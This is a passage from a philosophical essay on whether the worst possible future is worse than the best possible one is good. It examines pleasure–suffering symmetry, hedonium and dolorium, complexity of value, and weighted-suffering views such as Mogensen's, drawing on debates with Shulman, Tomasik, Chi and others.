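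Overwhelming pleasure also pushes other plans aside, but people rarely mind when it does. The loss of freedom therefore makes suffering worse without making pleasure correspondingly better. A designer might build a different cascade, in which pleasure sets off hope, affection and pride until they fill the mind. It is hard to say whether that would be as good as Minsky's cascade is bad, and the parallel lists don't settle it.

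The forum post *Pleasure and suffering are not conceptual opposites* draws a related distinction between unpleasantness, which it treats as the opposite of pleasure, and suffering, which it describes as unpleasantness combined with a desire that pulls at the attention. Pleasure can occur without any such pull. The post cites experiments in which dopamine-suppressing drugs reduced people's desire for drugs such as cocaine but not the pleasure they reported. Whether the unpleasantness of physical pain can be separated from its pull on the attention in the same way is still unsettled.

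If this is right, suffering has two intensities, one for each ingredient, and comparing it with bare pleasure is unfair. But that doesn't clearly make D larger than H. If pain must capture attention to count as suffering, then dolorium needs a mechanism that hedonium doesn't, which might make dolorium less energy-efficient than hedonium. Dolorium would be more efficient if capturing attention made pain far worse for very little extra energy.

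Philosophers also disagree about how far pain and pleasure are opposites. According to *Pain, Pleasure, and Unpleasure* (2014), it is open to doubt whether the pain of a hand in freezing water and the pleasure of a favourite wine are opposites, though they can plainly seem to be. Massin (2014), in *Pleasure and Its Contraries*, argues that pleasure has two contraries, "unpleasure" and a neutral state of hedonic indifference, and that mixed feelings do not undermine this view.

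Massin's picture suits the symmetry view because it provides a scale with a neutral point and two opposite directions. But the extremes are equal only if the scale also extends equally far in both directions, and it may not. A bank balance can be positive or negative, for example, yet the bank may limit overdrafts to £500 while letting savings grow without limit.

The neutral point can be hard to find. Tomasik imagines a simple learning program that receives rewards between 0 and 1. If 0.5 is neutral, a reward of 0.7 makes up for a reward of 0.3. If 1 is neutral, nearly everything the program experiences is suffering. The program would behave identically in both cases, so we can't work out from its behaviour which is right. This is less of a problem for minds modelled on ours, since people can usually tell whether an experience is pleasant, but the most efficient mind may be nothing like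 ours.

### Raising pleasure to parity

Shulman defended the view again in 2017, in the comments on the LessWrong argument about suffering risks. The commenter who had put r at about a million felt that creating one universe full of pleasure and another full of pain would be strongly negative overall. Shulman asked whether the commenter was comparing pleasures and pains of similar magnitude, because people tend not to. He also pointed out that people accept pain all the time for money, love, children and pleasure, and that mice will cross an electrified surface for a tastier treat.

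The commenter then said that if the same resources could create a box of pleasure and a box of pain, he would strongly object to creating both. Shulman conceded that with current technology, pain is easier to increase and takes fewer resources. He thought this was because animals look for shortcuts to pleasure, so natural selection favours the ones that can't easily find them, for example by spreading resistance to alcohol in populations that drink it. Animals don't look for shortcuts to their own pain, so natural selection hasn't blocked those.

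He didn't think this would hold for someone with fine control over a nervous system or a digital version of one. Such a person could make pleasures more intense and easier to trigger, until someone who had felt both would regard a second of the pleasure as roughly a fair exchange for a second of the most intense pain.

Shulman argued that engineered feelings should count by comparing them to a new sense given to someone born deaf. Surgeons with the right technology could install the nerves for hearing and also choose how painful certain sounds would be. That pain would be real, and he thought a pleasure added in the same way would count just as much. People sometimes dismiss such pleasures as "wireheading", the direct stimulation of the brain's reward system in place of anything worth achieving. Shulman replied that anyone who does so should dismiss engineered pains too.

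The commenter accepted that engineers could make beings for whom pain and pleasure take the same resources to produce, but doubted that humans would sympathise with those beings enough to give them the universe. Shulman answered with pain asymbolia, a condition in which people recognise pain but aren't distressed by it. Someone with the condition would still have reason to object to the torture of others, and to being tortured themselves the day after a cure. If never having felt a pain is no reason to ignore it, the same is true of pleasure.

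This is a good answer to anyone who gives unfamiliar pleasures no weight. It doesn't show that these pleasures deserve equal weight, which is a claim about w, and it didn't fully satisfy the commenter. He worried that a series of individually acceptable changes to his mind could leave him wanting something worthless. Until he better understood how to tell good changes from bad ones, he would keep discounting the judgments of heavily modified minds.

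That worry also applies to the test of parity. An engineer can get a mind to trade a second of agony for a second of bliss by making the bliss stronger, but also by making the mind less averse to agony or more willing to accept the trade. Tomasik notes that any computer can print a statement that an experience is worth being tortured for. The statement means something only if it reflects what is going on in the mind as a whole. Choices have the same weakness. In his example, people inject drugs using needles that may carry HIV, but their choice doesn't show that the drug gives them more pleasure than all the suffering they can expect from it. Still, Tomasik finds it plausible that some mind could make the trade for the right reasons, which is enough for Shulman's argument.

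Vinding asks what it could mean for a life to be "satisfying on balance" if the person living it says, in the middle of agony, that nothing could make up for it. Tomasik also describes the reverse case, a pleasure so intense that someone feeling it would accept an eternity of suffering to make it last a little longer. So judgements made in the moment don't favour either side until someone makes a moral decision about which moment to trust.

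### A reason or a default

Vinding's main complaint about the 2012 post is that it uses the words "by symmetry" without justifying the premise. He thinks the premise needs at least a minimal defence, given how many arguments there are against treating pleasure and suffering as symmetrical. The complaint is mostly fair, although the point about similar requirements is a very short defence of a kind.

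A fuller defence could start by supposing that every program that produces pain has a counterpart that uses the same energy to produce equally intense pleasure. A designer could then run the counterpart of the most efficient pain program, so H would be at least as large as D. If every pleasure program also has a painful counterpart, D is at least as large as H, and the two must be equal. On this reading, symmetry is a claim about how minds work. The comparisons by Tomasik and Minsky give it only partial support, because some components don't reverse.

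A partial failure need not change the ratio much, though. Suppose that the best pain program uses 100 joules, 90 of them on components that reverse cleanly. The other 10 run something with no counterpart, and the pleasure program needs 30 joules of different machinery in its place to reach the same intensity. The pleasure program then uses 120 joules, and D/H is 1.2. For the ratio to reach the thousands, either the part without a counterpart would have to account for nearly all the badness of agony, or the most intense possible pleasure would have to be far weaker than the worst pain. Minsky's loss of freedom is perhaps the best candidate for such a part, but nobody has shown that it accounts for that much of the badness.

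"By symmetry" could also mean something weaker, that nobody knows whether H or D is larger, so equality is the natural guess. Shulman's phrase "default expectation" suggests this. The weaker reading can be enough for someone who only maximises expected value. If there is an even chance that H is 10 and D is 1, or the other way round, both average 5.5, and the expected total is the same as if they were certainly equal. But the chance that r is close to 1 is then zero. The result also depends on the choice of units. If H is fixed at 1, then D is either 0.1 or 10, which averages 5.05, so the two averages are no longer equal.

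An appeal to ignorance also requires errors in the two directions to be equally likely, and Vinding denies this. Philosophers' views on the nature of pleasure and suffering range roughly from symmetrical to strongly negative. Some hold that pleasure is only the absence of disturbance, but hardly anyone holds that pain is only the absence of pleasure. A count of published views is weak evidence about how much pleasure or suffering a joule can produce, and some of the views are about value rather than efficiency. But someone who spread their confidence across all of these views would not arrive at equality, so they can't treat it as a neutral starting point.

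Shulman also appeals to data, saying that the symmetry seems to hold in the choices agents make and the number of neurons, or their equivalents, involved. Knutsson asks how such data could support H = D. This is hard to answer because Shulman accepts that the worst human pains may be stronger than the best human pleasures. Existing choices show that people and mice will trade pain for pleasure at some rate, but the claim that the most efficient minds would trade them one for one is a prediction about technology that doesn't exist.

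People who find the argument persuasive can still be cautious about it. One participant in the 2017 exchange, who used it against the ratio of a million, guessed there was a more than 25% chance that good things can be produced as efficiently as bad ones. That estimate makes equality a serious possibility but doesn't justify assuming it.

### The entropy objection

Gwern, a commenter on the 2012 post, rejected the idea that symmetry is the default. Far more physical states are deadly than healthy, so he saw no reason to expect as many pleasant mental states as painful ones. He added that neuroscience also supports asymmetry, since pleasure is hard to induce while stimulating some peripheral nerves is enough to cause horrific pain.

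Shulman said he had already dealt with such arguments when he set aside evolution. Gwern replied that his point didn't depend on evolution and was closer to thermodynamics. Entropy is roughly a measure of disorder, and there are many more ways for matter to be disordered than ordered. If pain consists of high-entropy states and pleasure of low-entropy ones, pleasure is harder to create and maintain, whoever creates it.

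Shulman accepted that a working body has lower entropy than a damaged one. But he said that evolution attached pain to damage, and that artificial minds need not have the same link. (He wrote that this ties pain to lower-entropy states, but his argument requires higher-entropy ones.) He gave a similar explanation for why pain is easy to cause. Damage happens at a particular place where a nerve can detect it, so animals evolved fairly direct connections between certain nerves and pain. Good things are harder to identify, and their connections to pleasure are less direct. An artificial mind wouldn't have to be built with these connections.

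The reply seems right, and there is a further reason to accept it. A damaged body is disordered, but the brain that feels the damage is highly organised, and if it becomes disordered enough it stops feeling anything. A cloud of hot gas has very high entropy and doesn't suffer. Dolorium would need memory, attention and perhaps reflection, so it would be as improbable an arrangement of matter as almost anything else a designer could make. The number of ways a body can go wrong is therefore weak evidence about the energy needed to run a mind in agony.

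Another comment on the post raised a version of the objection that is harder to answer. A mind with goals for the outside world and true information about it can be fully satisfied only if the world is the way it wants, and arranging a whole world takes far more order than arranging a brain. Hedonium avoids this problem because its pleasure doesn't depend on anything outside it. But if the best future also contains real friendship, knowledge or achievement, it must use resources on the surroundings that make those things real, which a future of pure agony doesn't need.

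## The view that the worst future is worse because disvalue is simpler to produce

If real friendship and knowledge need surroundings that agony doesn't, good things may cost more energy than bad ones. That would make r greater than 1 even if suffering had no extra moral weight. Chi's 2024 post is the main statement of this argument. Many people think that the most valuable things are complex mixtures of meaning, friendship, happiness, love, child-rearing and beauty, and they see little value in something as simple as a rat on heroin. Often the same people think that extreme pain is simple, and extremely bad all by itself. Chi finds it very plausible that energy produces complex goods much less efficiently than it produces suffering. (The post also argues from moral uncertainty and from unsatisfied preferences, but Chi thinks the argument from complexity is the most important.)

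Suppose that a unit of pain takes 0.1 joules to produce, as in the earlier examples, and a unit of complex good takes 20 times as much, or 2 joules. One unit of pain cancels out one unit of good, so w = 1. A civilisation with 1,000 joules can produce either 500 units of good or 10,000 units of pain, so the worst future is 20 times as bad as the best is good (r = 20). If the best future has a 10% chance and the worst a 1% chance, survival is worth 0.10B − 0.20B = −0.10B.

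Mixed futures also look worse at this ratio. If 95% of a future's resources go to complex goods and 5% to dolorium, that future is worth 0.95B − 0.05 × 20B = −0.05B, slightly worse than extinction.

### Complexity and energy

Chi says that people commonly define complexity as computational complexity, which translates directly into energy use. But the thesis usually called "complexity of value" uses Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces something. *Complexity of value*, an article on the thesis, states it as the claim that the things we want AI systems to want are complicated in this sense. So the thesis is about how much someone would have to write down to specify what is good, and it leaves open how much energy the good things would use once they existed.

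The amount of information needed to specify something doesn't determine how much energy it takes to produce. A program a few lines long can count upwards forever, using energy without limit, and a very long program can finish in a moment. A recording of a symphony contains far more information than a recording of one steady note, but takes about the same power to play at the same average volume.

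Wei Dai raised this objection in a 2017 exchange on LessWrong. The commenter who had put r at about a million had argued that pain is easier to achieve than everything humans value. Wei Dai answered that "easier to achieve" doesn't imply a larger maximum. The best future might take more time or effort to reach than the worst, but it could still be about as good as the worst is bad. The things humans want besides pleasure might be complex but require little mass or energy.

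Suppose that a civilisation has to spend a million joules once to work out what a good life contains, and that each unit of good then takes 0.1 joules to produce, the same as a unit of pain. With 2 million joules, it can produce 10 million units of good or 20 million units of pain, so r is 2. With a trillion joules, the design work uses only a millionth of the total, and r is almost exactly 1. For a civilisation with the energy of many stars, complexity can therefore keep r well above 1 only if it increases the energy needed for every unit of good.

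### How tightly good and bad lives can be packed

The commenter answered Wei Dai that pain depends only on what happens inside a mind, while human values are partly about the world outside it and so should take many more resources to satisfy. Lukas Gloor, a researcher on suffering risks, develops a similar idea in a comment on Chi's post.

Gloor asks what a utopia would need besides happiness. He imagines a world where everyone lives a varied and happy life in a private simulation. But all the lives follow much the same template, and the other characters aren't real. The software computes the most exciting response for each character and gives them fake memories of what they did off-screen. Gloor thinks this would be better than brains wired up for pleasure, but still not the utopia many people would choose, because they would want to meet real minds with their own memories and choices, even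 in a virtual world. He presumes that worlds where people can do this can't be packed too tightly with sentient minds.

Dystopias don't have this limit. They can be repetitive and solipsistic, and their inhabitants can have no freedom, without being any less bad. Gloor adds that these features might make a dystopia more horrifying. He concludes that more bad things fit into a dystopia than good things into a utopia, and that even people who otherwise treat good and bad symmetrically have some reason to accept this asymmetry.

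This is a better argument than the one from complexity alone, because contact with reality uses resources for as long as the good lives continue. A person with a hundred real friends does need a hundred other minds to exist, but each of those minds has a good life too, so the energy they use isn't overhead. The extra energy goes to the world they share, communication between them, and any additional size a mind needs to be capable of friendship or understanding. Suppose every mind uses one joule per second. If the shared world uses another 19 joules per second for each mind, a good life takes 20 times as much energy as an equally large mind in private agony. If the world adds only 0.1 joules per second, the factor is 1.1. Neither Chi nor Gloor estimates this extra energy, and without an estimate the argument establishes very little about r.

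Variety could require more resources than company. If a second copy of a good life adds no value, designers have to repeat the design work for every life instead of doing it once. The effect on r would then depend on how different two lives have to be. Variety would take almost no extra resources if a changed name and a different view from the window were enough, but it could take a lot if each life needed its own friendships, discoveries and works of art. It is also unclear whether copies of an agony should count in full when copies of a joy don't.

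### How easily a bad future comes about

Another participant in the 2017 exchange argued that creating value is "conjunctive" (many conditions have to hold at once), while creating disvalue is "disjunctive" (any one of several things is enough). A very good future has to eliminate or greatly reduce physical pain, boredom, injustice, loneliness, death and much else. Sadistic programmers, a failure of AI safety or a totalitarian takeover could each lead to a dystopia.

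If a good future needs ten independent conditions and each has a 90% chance of holding, the chance that all ten hold is only 35%. If ten independent disasters each have a 5% chance of happening, the chance of at least one is 40%. Disaster is then more likely than success, even though each condition is likely and each disaster is unlikely. In practice the conditions are probably not independent. The participant granted that an AI with the right values could secure all of them together, though building one would itself require many things to go right.

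All of this affects how likely the futures are but does not change r. Suppose the difficulty of meeting every condition lowers the chance of the best future from 10% to 5%. At r = 1, the value of survival then falls from 0.09B to 0.04B. If the chance stays at 10% but complex goods take 20 times as many resources to produce as pain, so that r = 20, survival is worth −0.10B. If both claims are true, it is worth −0.15B. But the claims need separate evidence, and a long list of conditions for a good future is evidence only about its probability.

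The same participant observed that even an untalented writer can make up a convincing dystopia, whereas hardly anyone can describe a utopia in concrete detail. This is some evidence that good futures are hard to specify, but very weak evidence about how much energy they need, since a future can be hard to describe and still need little energy.

Missing one of the conditions for a great future isn't enough to produce the worst one. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) considers value as the product of several factors. If four factors are at their maximum of 1 and the fifth is 0, the product is 0, so a single failure can destroy everything of value, but the result is only as bad as an empty future. LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value* similarly describes how a future shaped by the wrong values could be "just a dull, boring loss", without any attempt to be evil.

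The worst possible future also has to meet many conditions, including that all its resources go to producing the most intense pain minds can feel and that nobody is able to stop it. One participant in the 2017 exchange pointed out that maximising human suffering per unit of space and time would require as good a model of human values as building a friendly AI. Suffering on an astronomical scale would be relatively easy to produce, since it would only take vast numbers of people living in bad conditions with no way out. The claim that bad futures need just one thing to go wrong is fairly convincing for futures of this kind, but much less so for the worst possible future, which is the one r describes.

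A short description could even make suffering easier to prevent. The commenter who had argued against Wei Dai suggested that explaining to an AI what suffering is might rule out the worst futures without our having to specify the rest of human values. He thought this would still be very hard, because it requires solving the problem of consciousness, but perhaps easier than all the philosophy needed for a good future.

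### Complex bads and simple bads

One commenter on Chi's post didn't see why good things should be more complex than bad ones. Hostility, sadness and hate are the reverse of friendship, happiness and love, and they don't seem much simpler. The commenter imagined writing one program that makes two robots behave recognisably as friends and another that makes them behave as enemies. The two programs would presumably be similar in length.

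Another commenter replied that nobody needs to deny that complex bads exist. Almost everyone agrees that extreme suffering can be extremely bad, but far fewer agree that an equally simple good could be as good as extreme suffering is bad.

The reply is right about the structure of the argument. The worst future contains whichever bads produce the most disvalue per joule. If simple pain produces 10 units per joule, hatred and betrayal make the worst future worse if they produce 15, but make no difference if they produce 3. Complex bads can therefore raise r but not lower it, as long as simple pain is as bad as the argument assumes.

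To lower r, the objector has to say that simple pain isn't so bad and that the worst suffering needs complex machinery. Minsky's account of suffering gives this some support, since it describes a cascade in which pain takes over the mind's other plans and brings shame and fear with it. If a unit of terrible suffering also takes 2 joules to produce, and simpler pains are no more efficient, r falls from 20 back to 1. Chi anticipates this response and says that the argument isn't meant for people who think the worst suffering is complex. This restriction is reasonable, but it may exclude quite a lot of people once they think about what makes torture so bad. Even so, a mind that feels shame and fears the future probably needs less around it than a mind with real friends, so some of Gloor's asymmetry would remain.

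### What a complex good is worth

The ratio r compares the resources needed per unit of value with those needed per unit of disvalue, not the resources needed per hour of life. Suppose an hour of a rich, complex life uses 20 times as much energy as an hour of pain. Then r is 4 if the hour of rich life is 5 times as good as the hour of pain is bad, and 1 if it is 20 times as good.

A commenter on another copy of Chi's post suspected, mostly from introspection, that complex goods contain more value than simple goods or simple bads do. Their own joy, satisfaction and optimism had been far more durable than simple pleasures and pains, and in their view even depression and worry tend not to make a life bad overall. The first reply was that this might be true of life at present but not of optimised futures, because producing simple pain as efficiently as possible might create more disvalue than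 producing complex goods could create value.

A third person on the thread reported the opposite intuition. They said they would refuse 300 years of an overwhelmingly positive, complex life if it came with ten more years of severe depression, and that the choice wouldn't be difficult. If value adds up over time, this implies that a year of the depression is more than 30 times as bad as a year of the complex life is good. The first commenter didn't think such judgements could be combined across people, because each depends on one person's experiences and preferences. The judgements also concern human lives, which may be far from the best or worst that the same energy could support.

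### Simple pleasure and simple pain

A hedonist can reject the argument at the start, because hedonism holds that friendship, truth and freedom matter only because they lead to pleasure or prevent pain. The best future can then consist entirely of hedonium, and the resources needed for those other goods have no effect on r.

Pluralists can't ignore hedonium either, unless they think simple pleasure is nearly worthless. Suppose that hedonium and dolorium each produce 10 units of intensity per joule, and that a unit of simple pain has a disvalue of 1. Let f be the value of an equally intense unit of simple pleasure. Complex goods still produce 0.5 units of value per joule. A civilisation can choose hedonium over complex goods, so the most value it can get from a joule is the larger of 10f and 0.5. That makes r the smaller of 1/f and 20.

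If f is 1, then r is 1, and the extra resources that complex goods require make no difference. If f is 0.5, r is 2. For r to reach 20, a pluralist has to count simple pleasure at no more than a twentieth of the value of equally intense simple pain. The argument therefore depends mostly on the low value of f, which is a moral judgement. Counting pleasure at a twentieth gives the same ratio as multiplying the weight of pain by 20. Shulman's point about wireheading, that anyone who dismisses engineered pleasures should dismiss engineered pains too, also applies here.

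Pluralists have reasons for treating value and disvalue differently. One commenter on Chi's post gave the example of someone who is happy because they believe their partner loves them. Many people would discount that happiness if the partner was pretending, or was a simulation with no feelings, but hardly anyone would discount extreme suffering because it rested on a false belief. So a private simulation full of happiness might not be very good if its inhabitants' desires aren't really satisfied, while one full of torture would still be very bad.

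This explains why deception spoils some pleasures. A person who wants to be loved wants something to be true of the world, and a simulation can't make it true, whereas a person in agony wants the agony to stop, and no fact about the outside world makes that desire less frustrated. But a mind could want only for its present pleasure to continue. A simulation could fully satisfy that desire, and the mind would have no false belief to correct. The explanation therefore doesn't justify a low f for hedonium designed this way, unless there is something wrong with creating a desire in order to satisfy it.

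A pluralist could say instead that pleasure is very good only when it is a response to something that deserves it, such as a beautiful object or another person. On this view bare pleasure, however intense, has at most a little value. The parallel claim about pain is that it is very bad only as part of some larger whole, and few people would accept this about torture. The pluralist must therefore make an exception for pain. The exception may be correct, since the judgement that bare agony is terrible is about as secure as any moral judgement, but it is the asymmetry that the argument was supposed to avoid assuming.

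The judgement that bare pleasure is worth little is less secure, partly because people may be making the wrong comparison. f measures how much better a galaxy of blissful rats is than an empty galaxy, which has value zero. People may instead be comparing the rats with a galaxy of friendship and art, next to which they seem disappointing. When people picture a galaxy in agony, they probably do compare it with an empty one, because an empty galaxy would clearly be better. Anyone who uses the argument from complexity should make the same comparison for pleasure before deciding that f is close to zero.

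## The view that suffering counts for more than equally intense happiness

Many people explicitly hold that suffering matters more than happiness of the same intensity and duration, though they disagree about how much more. Some give suffering a finite extra weight, which multiplies r. Others think no amount of happiness can outweigh the worst suffering, which makes r larger than any number. Some think nothing is good in itself, so the best future is worth zero and r is undefined.

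### Pain as a greater bad than equal pleasure is a good

G. E. Moore wrote in 1903 that pain appears to be a far worse evil than pleasure is a good. He also thought we have no reason to assume that ethical truths are symmetrical. But he gave no argument for the claim about pain. Mathison (2018) tries to supply one in *Asymmetries and Ill-Being*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Toronto.

The claim needs a measure of intensity that doesn't already include value. If a unit of pleasure is defined as whatever makes up for a unit of pain, w is automatically 1. Thomas Hurka, who supervised the thesis, suggests comparing how much of a person's attention each feeling takes up. This may not be a fair measure, because if pain pulls at the attention in a way that pleasure needn't, a pain and a pleasure that take up equal attention may differ in intensity. Hurka also notes that we can meaningfully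 compare the intensity of torture with that of the pleasure of eating a jelly bean. But some philosophers doubt that a pain and a pleasure can ever be equally intense; if they are right, the whole view is undermined.

Much of the case for the asymmetry comes from a 1999 book by Jamie Mayerfeld. As Mathison recounts, Mayerfeld asks readers to imagine very intense suffering followed by equally intense happiness, and thinks the happiness would have to last much longer to make up for the suffering. He then imagines a drug that gives people a joy as intense as the pain that anaesthesia prevents. If pleasure and pain counted equally, providing this drug would be as important as providing anaesthesia, but hardly anyone thinks it would be.

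Mathison agrees with Mayerfeld's conclusion but sees another possible explanation for these judgements. The worst human pains seem to be more intense than any human pleasure, so people who try to imagine an equally intense pleasure probably imagine a weaker one. A variant of one of Derek Parfit's cases is less open to this explanation, because readers can start with a pleasure mild enough to imagine and then think of a pain to match. In this variant, a patient wakes up unsure whether he has already had an agonising operation, because it ends with a drug that erases his memory of it. He would be extremely upset to learn that it was still to come. If the operation caused intense pleasure instead, he would be only mildly disappointed to learn that it was over.

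Mathison relies most on testing pain and pleasure separately. Mayerfeld thinks twelve hours of extreme torture would be worse for a person than a lifetime of bleak, low-level misery. An eighty-year life is about 58,000 times as long as twelve hours, so if badness were proportional to intensity, the torture would have to be more than 58,000 times as intense as the misery. That is hard to believe, which supports Mayerfeld's claim that badness grows faster than intensity. Mathison finds no parallel for pleasure, since twelve hours of euphoria don't seem better than a lifetime of mild pleasures such as back rubs and good films.

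If this is right, w depends on intensity. Suppose the value of a pleasure equals its intensity, while the badness of a pain is the square of its intensity divided by 10. At intensity 10, both equal 10, so w is 1. At intensity 100, the pain is ten times as bad as the pleasure is good, and at intensity 1,000 it is a hundred times as bad. So r would depend heavily on how intense feelings can get. If engineers could make minds with far stronger pleasures and pains than ours, r would rise even if the maximum intensity of each increased by the same amount.

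But the problem with Mayerfeld's cases still partly applies to this test. Suppose the value of pleasure also grows with the square of its intensity, and the best euphoria is only 20 times as intense as a back rub. Twelve hours of euphoria would then be worth 4,800 hours of back rubs, or 200 days, which is far less than a lifetime. Under the same rule, torture would outweigh the bleak lifetime if it were about 242 times as intense as the bleakness. The same rule for pleasure and pain can therefore explain both judgements if pain has a wider range of intensity. The test gives some support to the claim that the badness of pain accelerates, but very little to the claim that the goodness of pleasure doesn't.

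### Weight for the person and weight in morality

Suffering could get its extra weight in two ways. A pain might be worse for the person who feels it than an equally intense pleasure is good for them, or a loss of well-being might count for more morally than an equal gain. Woodard distinguishes these claims in *The Value and Significance of Ill-Being*. Both could be true. If pain counts twice as much for the person, and negative well-being counts three times as much morally, w is 6.

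To test whether suffering counts for more in a person's life than equally intense happiness, Woodard imagines adding to his own life half an hour in a warm bath and half an hour of being cold, with the pleasure as intense as the pain. He can't say confidently whether the two together would make his life better or worse. He also suspects that he would call them equally intense only because he already thinks they matter equally.

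For the claim about morality, Woodard distinguishes a constant weight from a variable one. With a constant weight, the importance of helping someone drops in a single step when they reach the neutral point. He finds this a little odd, since we don't normally think that a person at the neutral point has enough. With a variable weight, making someone happier matters gradually less the better off they already are. This would raise r further, because nearly everyone in the best future is extremely happy.

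Toby Ord, in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013), objects to giving suffering extra weight in morality that it doesn't have in a person's well-being. Negative utilitarianism is a family of views on which we should above all reduce suffering, and happiness counts for less or not at all. Ord supposes that everyone could accept 5 units of suffering to gain 10 units of happiness, where a unit of each makes the same difference to their well-being. Everyone would be better off. But if suffering counts ten times as much in morality, the change is worth 10 − 50 = −40, and we ought to prevent it. He thinks it absurd that staying hungry to see the end of a film could be good for you but immoral because of the hunger.

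Woodard restates this as a conflict with the Pareto principle, on which an outcome can't be worse than another if it is better for some people and worse for none. He calls the objection powerful but not decisive, since other ethical views with serious support also conflict with the principle. The conflict is serious when the view is applied to whole futures, because it could rank a future below extinction even if everyone in it were glad to be alive.

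A defender can avoid this conflict between morality and self-interest by saying that the extra weight reflects only how bad suffering is for the person who suffers. If hunger is ten times as bad for the viewer as equally intense enjoyment is good, then staying for the end of the film makes the viewer worse off unless the enjoyment is over ten times as great. But the defender must then take the weight from people's considered trade-offs, or else claim that people are badly wrong about what is good for them. Someone who would accept an hour of hunger only for an hour of pleasure three times as intense has in effect given suffering a weight of 3, and Ord's objection doesn't apply to that weight.

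### One tortured mind and two blissful ones

Tomasik offers a thought experiment to reveal how much weight a person gives to suffering. You are alone in a room with a button. Pressing it will create one tortured mind and two blissful minds, with the torture and the bliss as symmetrical as they can be. You can do nothing to help the tortured mind. If you don't press the button, nothing happens. Tomasik finds it obvious that you shouldn't press it, and he suspects that at least half of people would agree, though he has no survey to confirm this.

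If the feelings are equally intense and last equally long, pressing the button is worth 2 − w. Refusing therefore commits a person only to a weight of at least 2, which would double r. Someone with a weight of 1,000 should refuse 999 blissful minds and accept 1,001. Only a person who would refuse any number of blissful minds is committed to the view that nothing can outweigh torture, and Tomasik's case, as stated, is much too weak to establish that view.

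The refusal may not even establish a weight of 2, because other things could explain it. People might find it hard to imagine bliss as intense as torture. Tomasik suggests comparing milder feelings, such as the fear of a person under interrogation and the joy of two lovers who kiss after a long separation, and thinks many people would still prefer to prevent the suffering. People might also refuse because they think it unfair for one mind to suffer while two others are happy. Tomasik suspects that more people would press the button if it created a single person who alternated between an hour of torture and two hours of bliss. He still would not press it, because the person gets no compensation during the hour of torture.

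A survey that Mathison describes suggests that concern for fairness can strongly affect which treatment people prefer. When one person has an equal chance of a slight or a very severe disability, respondents are roughly indifferent between curing the slight one and easing the severe one. When different people have the two disabilities, respondents would rather treat one severe case than a few hundred slight ones. Each treatment's benefit is the same size in both questions, so the feeling that suffering comes first may partly be a view about how benefits should be distributed, which doesn't change how bad a given pain is.

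Tomasik also grants that evolution probably shaped his intuition by making bad experiences stronger than good ones. He doesn't think this undermines the intuition, since any set of values has some cause of this kind. In a reply for the Center for Reducing Suffering, Vinding adds that evolution could have biased people the other way, because creatures that want to go on living almost no matter what have a motive to believe that happiness makes up for suffering. We don't know how large either bias is, so this exchange gives little guidance about w.

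### Mogensen's argument

Mogensen's argument in *The weight of suffering* (*Journal of Philosophy*, 2024) leads to the stronger view that some suffering cannot be compensated for at all. The argument concerns whole lives and starts from five premises.

- Completeness: of any two populations, at least one is at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
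- Separability: people whom a choice doesn't affect make no difference to which option is better.
- Denial of the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion: some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of lives that are only just not worth living.
- Outweighing: adding good lives, however many and however good, makes things worse if enough bad lives come with them, even if each bad life is only slightly bad.

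The Reverse Repugnant Conclusion is the claim that a large enough population of people whose lives are all almost worth living is worse than ten billion people in lifelong agony. It is named after Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion, which says that a large enough population of lives barely worth living is better than ten billion excellent lives. Many philosophers find both claims very hard to believe.

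The proof starts from the premise that ten billion tortured lives are worse than any number of slightly bad ones. It follows that a single tortured life is too. If one tortured life were no worse than a million slightly bad lives, two would be no worse than two million, and ten billion would be no worse than ten million billion, which contradicts the premise. By the outweighing premise, adding any number of wonderful lives makes things worse if some number of slightly bad lives is added with them. A single tortured life is worse than that number of slightly bad lives, so adding the wonderful lives together with one tortured life also makes things worse.

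If this is right, a future with 10²⁸ blissful people and one tortured person is worse than an empty one, and no finite r describes a worst future full of tortured lives. Mogensen doesn't ask readers to accept the view. He thinks its biggest drawback is that it seems to make human extinction desirable, since someone in the future will almost certainly have a tortured life.

The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comments on Mogensen's "The weight of suffering"* replies that the conclusion compares terrible lives only with good ones. So someone can accept the conclusion and still think that killing people, or frustrating their wish to live, is bad enough to make a violent extinction worse than survival. This is correct, but it gives less reason to think that a peaceful extinction would be worse than a future with 10²⁸ happy people and one tortured person.

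Anyone who believes that r is 1, or any other finite number, has to reject a premise. Mogensen can't take seriously giving up transitivity. Giving up separability could make the case for having children depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived. He finds it plausible to give up completeness, but that helps very little, because some number of tortured lives would still outweigh any number of good ones. If that number is ten billion, it is only one in a billion billion of the expected future population, which one estimate puts at 10²⁸ people.

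A defender of symmetry should accept the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion, because the additive formula for r already implies it. If a tortured life is worth −1,000 and a slightly bad life is worth −1, then ten billion tortured lives are worth −10¹³, and more than 10¹³ slightly bad lives are worse.

More generally, Mogensen's premises together rule out treating good and bad alike. Anyone who treats them alike and accepts the outweighing premise should also accept its mirror image, that enough barely good lives can outweigh any number of terrible ones. Suppose a million barely good lives outweigh one tortured life, and two million slightly bad lives outweigh the million good ones. Then the million good lives plus the tortured one are better than nothing, while the same million plus the two million slightly bad ones are worse than nothing. By separability, we can remove the million good lives from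 both sides, so one tortured life is better than two million slightly bad ones. Repeating the comparison for ten billion tortured lives gives the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion, which Mogensen's premises exclude.

Someone who can't accept the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion can instead reject the outweighing premise and its mirror image. Nebel's *Totalism Without Repugnance* develops such a theory. In a simple version, each life has two scores, one for what is deeply important and one for everything else, and the second only breaks ties in the first. An excellent life might score (1, 0), a tortured life (−1, 0) and a slightly bad life (0, −1). No number of slightly bad lives is as bad as one tortured life, but an excellent life exactly cancels a tortured one, so r can still be 1.

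Avoiding the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion in this way means accepting that one excellent life justifies any number of slightly bad ones. This would matter a great deal today, because the United States produced nearly 9 billion chickens for meat in 2007, and Mogensen thinks such lives may be only just not worth living. If so, the best human lives would outweigh the chickens' lives, however many there were. For someone who already adds up pleasure and pain, accepting the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion seems the better option.

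### The jump, and the test of consent

An argument from Ord supports rejecting the same premise. It starts with a long series of pains, from extreme agony down to a pinprick, each barely distinguishable from the next. If there are a thousand steps and each pain is at most twice as bad as the one below it, agony is at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times as bad as a pinprick, which is an enormous but finite number. Some amount of happiness outweighs a pinprick, so some vastly larger amount outweighs the agony. Anyone who denies this has to accept a jump somewhere in the series, for instance that one of two almost identical pains is infinitely worse than the other.

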